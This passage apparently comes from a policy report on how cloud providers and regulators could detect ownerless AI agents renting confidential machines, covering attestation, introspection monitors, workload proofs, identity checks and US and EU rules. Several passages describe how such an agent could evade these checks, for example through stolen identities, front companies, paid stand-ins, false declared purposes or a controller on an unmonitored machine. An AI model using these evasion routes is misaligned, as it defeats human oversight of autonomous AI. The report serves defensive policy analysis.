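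The provider could also require the model's hash to match one on a list of approved models. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system that hashes a model when it arrives and stops if the hash is wrong. Requiring a match would stop an agent that ran a modified model, but not one that ran the same popular open model as the hospital.

Extending the check to the instructions is harder. Microsoft's confidential inference service on Azure publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). That suits a service whose operator chooses the system prompt, but on a rented machine the tenant chooses it, and most of an agent's instructions could arrive later as ordinary requests.

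A more useful step would be to restrict what the approved software can do. MIRI recommends a minimal image without a package manager, command line or remote login. If the image also couldn't open outside connections, an agent confined to it couldn't rent another machine or download a new program. But the agent could run its controlling program on a cheap ordinary machine and use the approved server only to generate text. More generally, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) point out in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that protecting one component of an AI agent system doesn't automatically protect the tools, storage and other agents that component works with.

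An approved list could therefore force an ownerless AI to use common software, and perhaps a common model, but the provider couldn't use the list to distinguish that AI from a legitimate tenant running the same software and model.

### A monitor that the tenant's software can't reach

Two research prototypes restore virtual machine introspection to confidential virtual machines (CVMs), but make it available to the owner, who may want to look for malware without exposing anything to the provider.

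Schwarz and Rossow (2024), in *00SEVen*, built one for AMD's SEV-SNP, which can divide a CVM into four privilege levels. Their monitor occupies the highest level and the operating system runs at a lower one. The monitor can read the operating system's memory, but the operating system can't read or change the monitor. A scan has four steps:

1. The owner's computer connects to the monitor over an encrypted channel and checks an attestation report that covers the monitor's code and privilege level.
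2. The monitor pauses the operating system and changes its saved registers so that the hypervisor can't restart it during the scan.
3. The owner requests particular parts of memory, such as the list of running programs, and looks for signs of tampering.
4. The owner lets the operating system continue or keeps it paused for further investigation.

In tests, 00SEVen detected four Linux rootkits. One gave ordinary programs administrator rights, one logged keystrokes, one hid files and running programs, and one weakened the random numbers used to make cryptographic keys. Median remote scan times ranged from 131 to 282 milliseconds, depending on the rootkit. Across ten general checks, remote scans took 20% longer on average than conventional introspection of an unprotected machine. The monitor reserves 256 megabytes of memory and doesn't slow the machine between scans.

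00SEVen can also identify which program opened a suspicious network connection, and doing so took about 122 milliseconds. This would help a provider follow up a complaint that included an internet address, but the prototype gives the answer to the virtual machine's owner, not the provider.

RealmEye, which Qu and colleagues published in August 2026, does a similar job on Arm's CCA. Arm's design has no separate privilege levels inside the virtual machine, so RealmEye runs outside it, in the trusted Realm Management Monitor. It scans the machine just before letting it resume, so nothing inside can change during the scan. One check reads the list of running programs directly from the kernel's memory. Another looks for tampering in the table of functions that programs use to request services from the kernel.

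Qu and colleagues tested RealmEye on Diamorphine, the rootkit that Schwarz and Rossow had also used, which hides files and programs. RealmEye found the hidden program and detected tampering in both table entries they checked. It raised no false alarms on a clean system.

The measurements come from a simulator because no commercial CCA hardware was available. Reading a list of 50 programs took about 1.2 million processor cycles, and checking the table took about 192 million. The simulator leaves out the processor's caches, so these figures don't show how long a scan would take on a real server.

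RealmEye's full scan returns 16 bytes, containing the number of running programs and a status code. A provider could receive a result like that without learning much about an innocent tenant. But RealmEye can also answer requests to read any part of the machine's memory, so the tenant's privacy depends on which requests the monitor accepts and who can send them.

### Could the monitor report to the provider?

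Both prototypes assume that the machine's operating system may be hostile, which is also the right assumption when the tenant is the suspect. But both send their findings to the owner. An ownerless agent that rented its own machine would receive the findings itself and could ignore them, or it could choose not to install the monitor.

To use a monitor like 00SEVen, a provider would have to require tenants to run an image containing it and check the image's measurement, so this approach also depends on an approved list. The monitor would also have to accept the provider's requests. A tenant would find it harder to avoid a monitor like RealmEye, which sits beneath every CVM on the server. Attestation should still reveal the monitor, so a tenant who objected could go to another provider.

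It is less clear what the monitor should look for. Rootkits are fairly easy to recognise because they change parts of the kernel that should stay the same. An AI agent can run as an ordinary program without tampering with anything. Reporting that a machine runs a language model wouldn't single out the agent. The monitor could look for better evidence in the agent's instructions, but it would have to interpret private text, perhaps with another AI model. That would be more intrusive than checking a table and would probably produce more mistakes.

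Both prototypes also read only the main processor's memory and registers. They might find an agent's controlling program or its passwords there, but they would miss model weights stored only in a GPU's memory.

### Proving one fact about a workload

A third approach, which Heim and colleagues call "detailed workload verification", would let the tenant prove something specific about its workload and keep the rest private. For example, an AI developer could run an agreed safety test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and share only the signed result with its provider or a regulator. The developer might also prove that it had or hadn't used a particular dataset in training. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated these methods in production.

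*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for measuring how much computing a tenant uses. Meters on the chip would count its activity, and the chip would sign the total with its own key. A regulator could then check, without seeing the model, whether a training run exceeded a legal threshold. A dishonest tenant might tamper with the meters, add irrelevant calculations to disguise the work or split it among several providers.

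Schnabl and colleagues built a working prototype for safety tests:

1. The auditor and the model's developer each check the TEE's attestation, then send it their encrypted tests and model.
2. The TEE runs the tests and publishes a signed result that includes hashes of the model and the tests.
3. When a TEE later loads the model to serve users, it checks that the hash matches the tested model.
4. Each user receives a signed statement linking the answer to that model and its test result.

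The prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 without a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on an unprotected processor and $0.12 on a GPU, and was about 100 times slower than the GPU. Most of this penalty comes from not using a GPU, so a version using the newest confidential GPUs should be far cheaper.

Imamura's method checks secret software. One TEE compiles the source code and signs a statement linking the source's hash to the compiled program's measurement. A second TEE tests the same source and signs the results. A provider that saw the program's measurement could then confirm that the source had passed the tests, without seeing the source or the program. Imamura's proof of concept covered the testing stage, using a tool that looks for security flaws in Python code.

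A developer could run many tests and show the provider only the favourable results. Imamura therefore recommends that the checker specify the required tests in advance. The result also depends on the quality of the test, since a program may have flaws that a tool fails to find.

### Can a tenant prove that it has an owner?

A proof about a workload's code and data can't directly show that a person is responsible for the workload. The closest equivalent might be a proof that the software stops unless it regularly receives a signature from a registered person. MIRI suggests using signatures in a similar way to control access to AI services. But an AI could hold the signing key, so somebody outside the machine would have to check who controlled the key.

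An ownerless AI could also decline to provide any proof. Refusal would be useful evidence only if nearly all legitimate tenants complied. In the earlier invented example, 20 of 100,000 tenants were ownerless AI workloads. If 99% of the legitimate tenants provided the proof and none of the ownerless ones could, about 1,000 legitimate tenants would still not provide it, so only about 2% of the tenants without a proof would be ownerless.

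| Approach | Who has to cooperate? | What does the provider learn? | How would an ownerless AI fare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved measurements | The tenant, and whoever maintains the list | Which approved software is running | It passes if it uses approved software |
| Protected monitor | The provider and whoever supplies the monitor; with a design like 00SEVen, also the tenant | Answers to the permitted requests, which could include anything in the machine's memory | The monitor finds it only if it knows what to look for |
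| Proof of a property | The tenant, and whoever designs and runs the test | The result of the test | It can pass a test of its software or refuse to take one |

### What exists today

The basic tools for checking measurements are already in products, but the systems that would report to a provider or regulator are mostly prototypes or proposals.

| Stage in late 2026 | Examples | Who receives the evidence? |
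|---|---|---|
| Available | Launch attestation, Linux's file log, confidential containers, Azure's published policy for AI inference | Mainly tenants and the users of AI services |
| Prototype | 00SEVen and RealmEye | The machine's owner |
| Prototype | The testing systems by Schnabl and colleagues and by Imamura | Users, customers or regulators |
| Proposal | Signed computing meters on AI chips | Regulators or auditors |
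| No working design found | A compulsory monitor that looks for ownerless AI, or a proof that a workload has an owner | Providers or regulators |

Forough and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI agents in general. They think several of the hardware components are ready for targeted use, but they found no established system that combines them to protect an agent end to end. They also cite a 2025 industry survey in which 18% of organisations were using confidential computing in production and another 57% were testing it. A provider that required attestation from every tenant would therefore be asking many of them to adopt something new.

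### Could protected hardware make oversight easier?

The same hardware that hides a workload could help outsiders check it. A June 2026 essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that regulators can check how a service handles data without seeing the data. The essay is by a fellow in MIRI's governance programme and doesn't necessarily represent the institute's views. The service's software could send every request through an access check, a safety filter and a log. The hardware would attest that this software was running, and auditors would examine its code. A second private system could review any conversations the filter flagged.

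An ordinary server can't provide comparable evidence, so its users have to trust the operator's account of what it runs. According to the essay, companies such as Apple and WhatsApp already let users' software check the attestation of their private AI services. An auditor could use much of the same technology, and companies would have a commercial reason to maintain it.

This argument is strongest for an AI service with a known operator and fixed software. It could also apply indirectly to ownerless agents that buy their answers from a commercial service, since they would have to get past that service's access checks and filters even if no employee could read their prompts. An agent with its own copy of an open model could avoid those checks and filters, unless providers stopped renting out general-purpose confidential machines.

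MIRI's essay acknowledges several gaps. An attestation report covers one machine, so a dishonest data-centre operator could show an auditor that machine while running an unmonitored one beside it. In the essay's example, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs hides 1% of its capacity. The hidden GPUs could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strict limit in a treaty MIRI has proposed, in a little under four months. The measurement might also omit settings that change how the software behaves, and the system relies on chipmakers to protect their signing keys.

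The hidden-machine problem is less serious when the provider is checking its own tenants, because the provider knows which machines it has started. It also has less reason to worry about forged attestation, since the known attacks require control of the host or physical access to the server, which a tenant wouldn't normally have. A regulator checking the provider would have to take both risks seriously.

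Compulsory monitoring also creates a risk for innocent tenants. A monitor built to detect one kind of AI agent could later search for copyrighted files or political material. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use poorly designed hardware checks to expand surveillance, and call for rules on who can access the information and how it can be used. Publishing the monitor's code would help outsiders notice a change, because new code has a new measurement. But tenants couldn't refuse the change if every provider had to use the same monitor.

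Attackers could also target the monitor. 00SEVen has about 13,300 lines of trusted code, much less than a full operating system, but that code can read everything in the machine and has to handle data that the suspect controls. Schwarz and Rossow had to add checks to stop malware from making the monitor overwrite its own memory. A flaw in a monitor like RealmEye could be worse, because it runs in a component that manages every CVM on the server. A tenant that broke into it might be able to read other tenants' memory, including the hospital's patient notes.

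## What rules could govern who rents confidential machines?

Technical checks can't show that somebody is responsible for a rented machine. Rules about accounts might work better, because a provider can ask for information before the machine starts and refuse anyone who doesn't supply it. But most existing and proposed rules of this kind target foreign hackers or Chinese companies that need large amounts of computing, so they would rarely affect an AI agent that rents one GPU.

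### The unfinished US identity rule

Foreign hackers can rent American servers to attack American targets. The White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021) therefore directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), President Biden's 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, extended the plan to foreign companies that resell American cloud services and required providers to report foreign customers who train large AI models.

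The Department of Commerce (2024) combined the two orders in one proposed rule. Each provider would run a "customer identification program", similar to a bank's checks on new customers. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* notes that providers would have to identify the beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns or controls the account) of every account, American or foreign. The definition of a cloud service was broad enough to cover the rental of a single small machine.

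President Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025 but left the 2021 order in place. The 2021 order depends on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that the president must renew each year. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* renewed the emergency in March 2026 and still lists the 2021 order. A parallel White House message to Congress (2026) marks only the AI order as revoked.

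As of December 2026, Commerce appears to have neither finalised nor withdrawn the proposal. It could probably still finalise the identity-check requirements under the 2021 order, but the order behind the parts on resellers and AI training is no longer in force. For now, US law seems to contain no general duty to verify who rents a machine, confidential or not.

### What replaced it covers only large rentals

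The closest thing to a successor is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an export rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers.

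The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of chip power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100 GPUs, so a server with eight reaches about 1% of the threshold. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company can't avoid the threshold by spreading its work across them. But an ownerless agent has no headquarters, and could run many copies of itself without coming near the threshold.

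Congress has considered two related bills:

- **The Remote Access Security Act:** This would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled chips directly. The bureau has not treated cloud services as exports, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) explains. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress at the end of July.
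- **The Cloud Security Act:** Two members of the House introduced this in June. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to Commerce, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

NVIDIA may also be checking customers itself. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that the company wants to know who the smaller GPU clouds' customers are, and how much capacity each needs, before it allocates chips. NVIDIA declined to comment. Such a list would probably be most informative about large customers, since a cloud can't name in advance everyone who will rent a GPU for an afternoon.

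Heim and colleagues also focus on large customers. They want providers to keep records, verify what customers tell them and cut off those who break the rules, but suggest waiving these requirements for smaller customers. That makes sense for overseeing the development of the most advanced models, which is their purpose, but an ownerless agent may need only one GPU, or none.

### What EU law allows and requires

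The EU's Digital Services Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, treats cloud hosting as a "hosting service". Article 8 bars any general obligation on providers to monitor what they store or to look actively for illegal activity. A member state therefore couldn't order providers to scan every rented machine for criminal AI agents. The article doesn't stop a provider from looking voluntarily, and authorities can still order action in a specific case.

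A host's duties grow once it learns of a problem. Under Article 6, a host that knows about illegal activity or content has to act quickly or it may lose its protection from liability. Article 16 requires hosts to let anyone notify them of illegal content. Article 18 requires a host to tell the police promptly if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

These duties are awkward to apply to confidential machines. A notice has to be precise enough for a careful host to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination, but the host can't look inside the machine to check. Under the act's recitals, hosts should remove only the specific illegal item, but the host of a confidential machine can usually only stop the whole machine or block its network access. The act covers illegal content, so a notice based only on an AI having no owner might not trigger any duty.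 A complaint about fraud would be much more likely to trigger one.

### Identity checks and a responsible person

An identity check before someone rents a confidential GPU would give investigators a name to start from and could connect accounts that otherwise look unrelated. Heim and colleagues argue that such records help link computing to real people and work out responsibility after an incident. They propose letting regulators see general usage data on request, but keeping the detailed records confidential unless they are needed for an investigation or court case.

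The check works only if the identity is real. An agent could buy a stolen identity, pay someone to open an account, or hijack an account that has already passed. It could also set up a company, which would look more normal than an individual renting data-centre hardware. Stricter document checks would make this more expensive but would also turn away more legitimate customers, such as people whose papers the provider's software doesn't recognise.

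On resold machines, the owner of the hardware may not know the customer. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the US proposal ignored "market realities" about who has access to customer information. A workable rule would have to put the duty on whoever deals with the customer, including GPU marketplaces.

Requiring customers to name a responsible person goes further, because the provider then has someone to call and a court has someone it can order to unlock the disk. Naming a company's beneficial owner may not be enough, since the owner may not know what one of its machines is doing. The rule would need to require that the named person have the authority and practical ability to stop the workload.

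That person might later leave the company, lose interest or die. The provider could require them to confirm every month that they are still in charge, and suspend the machine if they don't. Confirmation by email would prove little, because an AI agent could send it. A face-to-face check would be much harder to fake, but it would be a heavy burden for a student who rents a GPU for a weekend. The rule could also lead people to lend their names for a fee, as some company directors already do.

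### Declared purposes

A provider could ask each tenant what the machine is for and compare the answer with its telemetry. In an example from Heim and colleagues, a developer claims to be training several small models rather than one large model that it would have to report to the government. The provider checks whether the usage fits that claim and flags the case if it doesn't.

This works best when the provider can measure something that would contradict a false answer, which it usually can't on a small rental. An agent that commits fraud could say it runs a customer-service chatbot, and the GPU's power draw would fit that answer.

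The November export rule has a similar problem on a larger scale. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in online shops, so whether a data centre needs a licence can depend on what its customer does with the chips. If the customer uses confidential machines, the data centre may have to rely largely on the customer's word.

A declaration still has some legal value, because a false one is a clear breach of contract that the provider can act on. Making one takes an honest company little effort if the categories are broad. Narrow categories would be harder for researchers and new businesses, who often don't know what they will be running next month.

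### Suspension with a right of appeal

Providers such as AWS can already suspend a risky tenant, so a new rule would mainly give tenants more protection and providers a clearer standard. It could require providers to record their reasons, choose the least harmful measure that would work, and have a person review the decision within a day. Heim and colleagues suggest milder measures than a full shutdown, such as reducing a tenant's computing power, and compare temporary limits to a bank holding a transaction for review.

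In the EU, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act already requires hosts to give reasons when they suspend a service over illegal content or a breach of their terms. The internal appeals process in Article 20 applies to online platforms but not to ordinary cloud hosting, so a cloud tenant may have to rely on the provider's own process or go to court.

An appeal could also help to identify ownerless workloads. A hospital can send an employee with proof of identity, and could let an independent examiner inspect the machine. An agent could write a convincing letter, but would find it harder to produce a person who knows what the workload does and accepts liability for it. The appeal has to be fast, because a day without patient records does harm.

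### Confidential mode for verified accounts only

The last option lets anyone rent ordinary machines but reserves confidential mode for tenants who have passed an identity check. Of the five options, only this one restores the provider's ability to read memory.

The earlier invented example, with 100,000 tenants and 20 ownerless workloads, shows the possible benefit. Suppose 90% of the legitimate tenants verify themselves and none of the ownerless workloads do. Among the unverified accounts, a detector with the same error rates would flag about 306 legitimate tenants and all 20 ownerless workloads. About 6% of those alarms would be real, compared with 0.6% across all tenants, and the provider could read the flagged accounts' memory to find out which. But if half of the ownerless workloads used stolen identities to pass verification, those 10 would keep their encryption and look more trustworthy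 than before.

The benefit of withholding confidential mode also depends on whether the provider can and will inspect the customer's machine. On AWS, withholding it would restore very little access, because Nitro already keeps staff out of customers' machines. On other clouds, the provider would need terms that allow it to inspect a suspect's machine.

Requiring identity checks only for confidential GPUs should be easier to enforce than requiring them for every GPU, because only some recent GPUs have a confidential mode and fewer companies offer it. An agent willing to risk inspection could still rent an ordinary machine anonymously. The rule would become harder to apply if providers made confidential mode the default, since they would then have to switch off a standard protection for anyone who wouldn't identify themselves.

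| Rule | What it restores | Who bears the burden | How it could fail | Use against small rentals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | A name, and links between accounts | All tenants, small providers and resellers | Stolen identities, front companies, hijacked accounts | Moderate, if there is no size threshold |
| Named responsible person | Someone to question, order or sue | Small organisations and individuals | Paid stand-ins; the person loses interest or dies | Moderate, if the provider repeats the check |
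| Declared purpose | A claim to compare with telemetry | Researchers and new businesses | A false answer that fits the readings | Low |
| Suspension with appeal | A clear basis for acting before there is proof | Tenants whom the provider wrongly suspects | Copies restart elsewhere; the appeal is too slow | High once the provider has a good lead |
| Confidential mode for verified accounts only | The ability to read unverified tenants' memory | People who need both anonymity and encryption | Stolen identities; providers that don't or can't look | Moderate to high on clouds that can read memory |

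### Objections from providers

Providers objected to the 2024 proposal mainly over cost and clarity. The i2Coalition argued that the definition of a cloud service had no coherent scope, and that the rule didn't specify what a "risk-based" identity check would have to include. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for an assessment of the costs to small businesses and wanted Commerce to handle the two executive orders in separate rules. Separate rules look sensible in hindsight, because the identity rule would not have depended on the AI order.

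The US Commerce Department thought many providers already collected the information. Gilbert + Tobin's *The Long Arm of US AI Regulation Reaches Through the Cloud* suggested this might be a "pious hope". Both could be partly right, since collecting a name and a card number is routine but verifying them takes additional work. A large cloud provider could spread the cost of verification over millions of customers, while a small GPU firm might lose customers to a foreign competitor that doesn't ask for the information.

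Both industry groups preferred programmes to deter abuse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce expected good security practice to work better than identity checks. It may well be right about hackers, whose attacks leave traces that providers can learn to recognise. An ownerless agent that attacked nobody might leave no such traces, so for agents like this the programmes would supplement identity checks rather than replace them.

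### Should small rentals stay anonymous?

The privacy objection is strongest for small rentals. A journalist might rent a machine to receive leaked documents, and a dissident might rent one to run a banned website. Encryption protects what is on the machine, but if the provider verifies names, anyone who obtains its records can learn who is running it. A government could also require names in order to stop rogue AI and later use the records to find its critics.

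Heim and colleagues acknowledge the danger of misuse and government overreach. They answer that their proposal covers only a few companies running very large workloads, and that privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR mainly protect individuals. This is a good defence of rules for large rentals, but it doesn't work for rules that reach small ones, because many small tenants are individuals.

Reserving confidential mode for verified accounts would reduce this conflict, since people could still rent ordinary machines without giving a name. But the journalist and the dissident would have to choose between anonymity and protection from the provider, and they may need both. An independent organisation could check identities, give the provider only a token, and reveal the name if a court ordered it to. That would keep names out of the provider's records, but tenants would have to trust the organisation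 and the courts.

Every version of such a rule also depends on other providers and countries adopting similar ones. Heim and colleagues warn that AI developers could move to places with weaker oversight. A small agent could move much more easily than a company training a model on thousands of GPUs. A rule that covered only the largest American clouds might therefore inconvenience many of their customers without stopping an ownerless agent from renting elsewhere.
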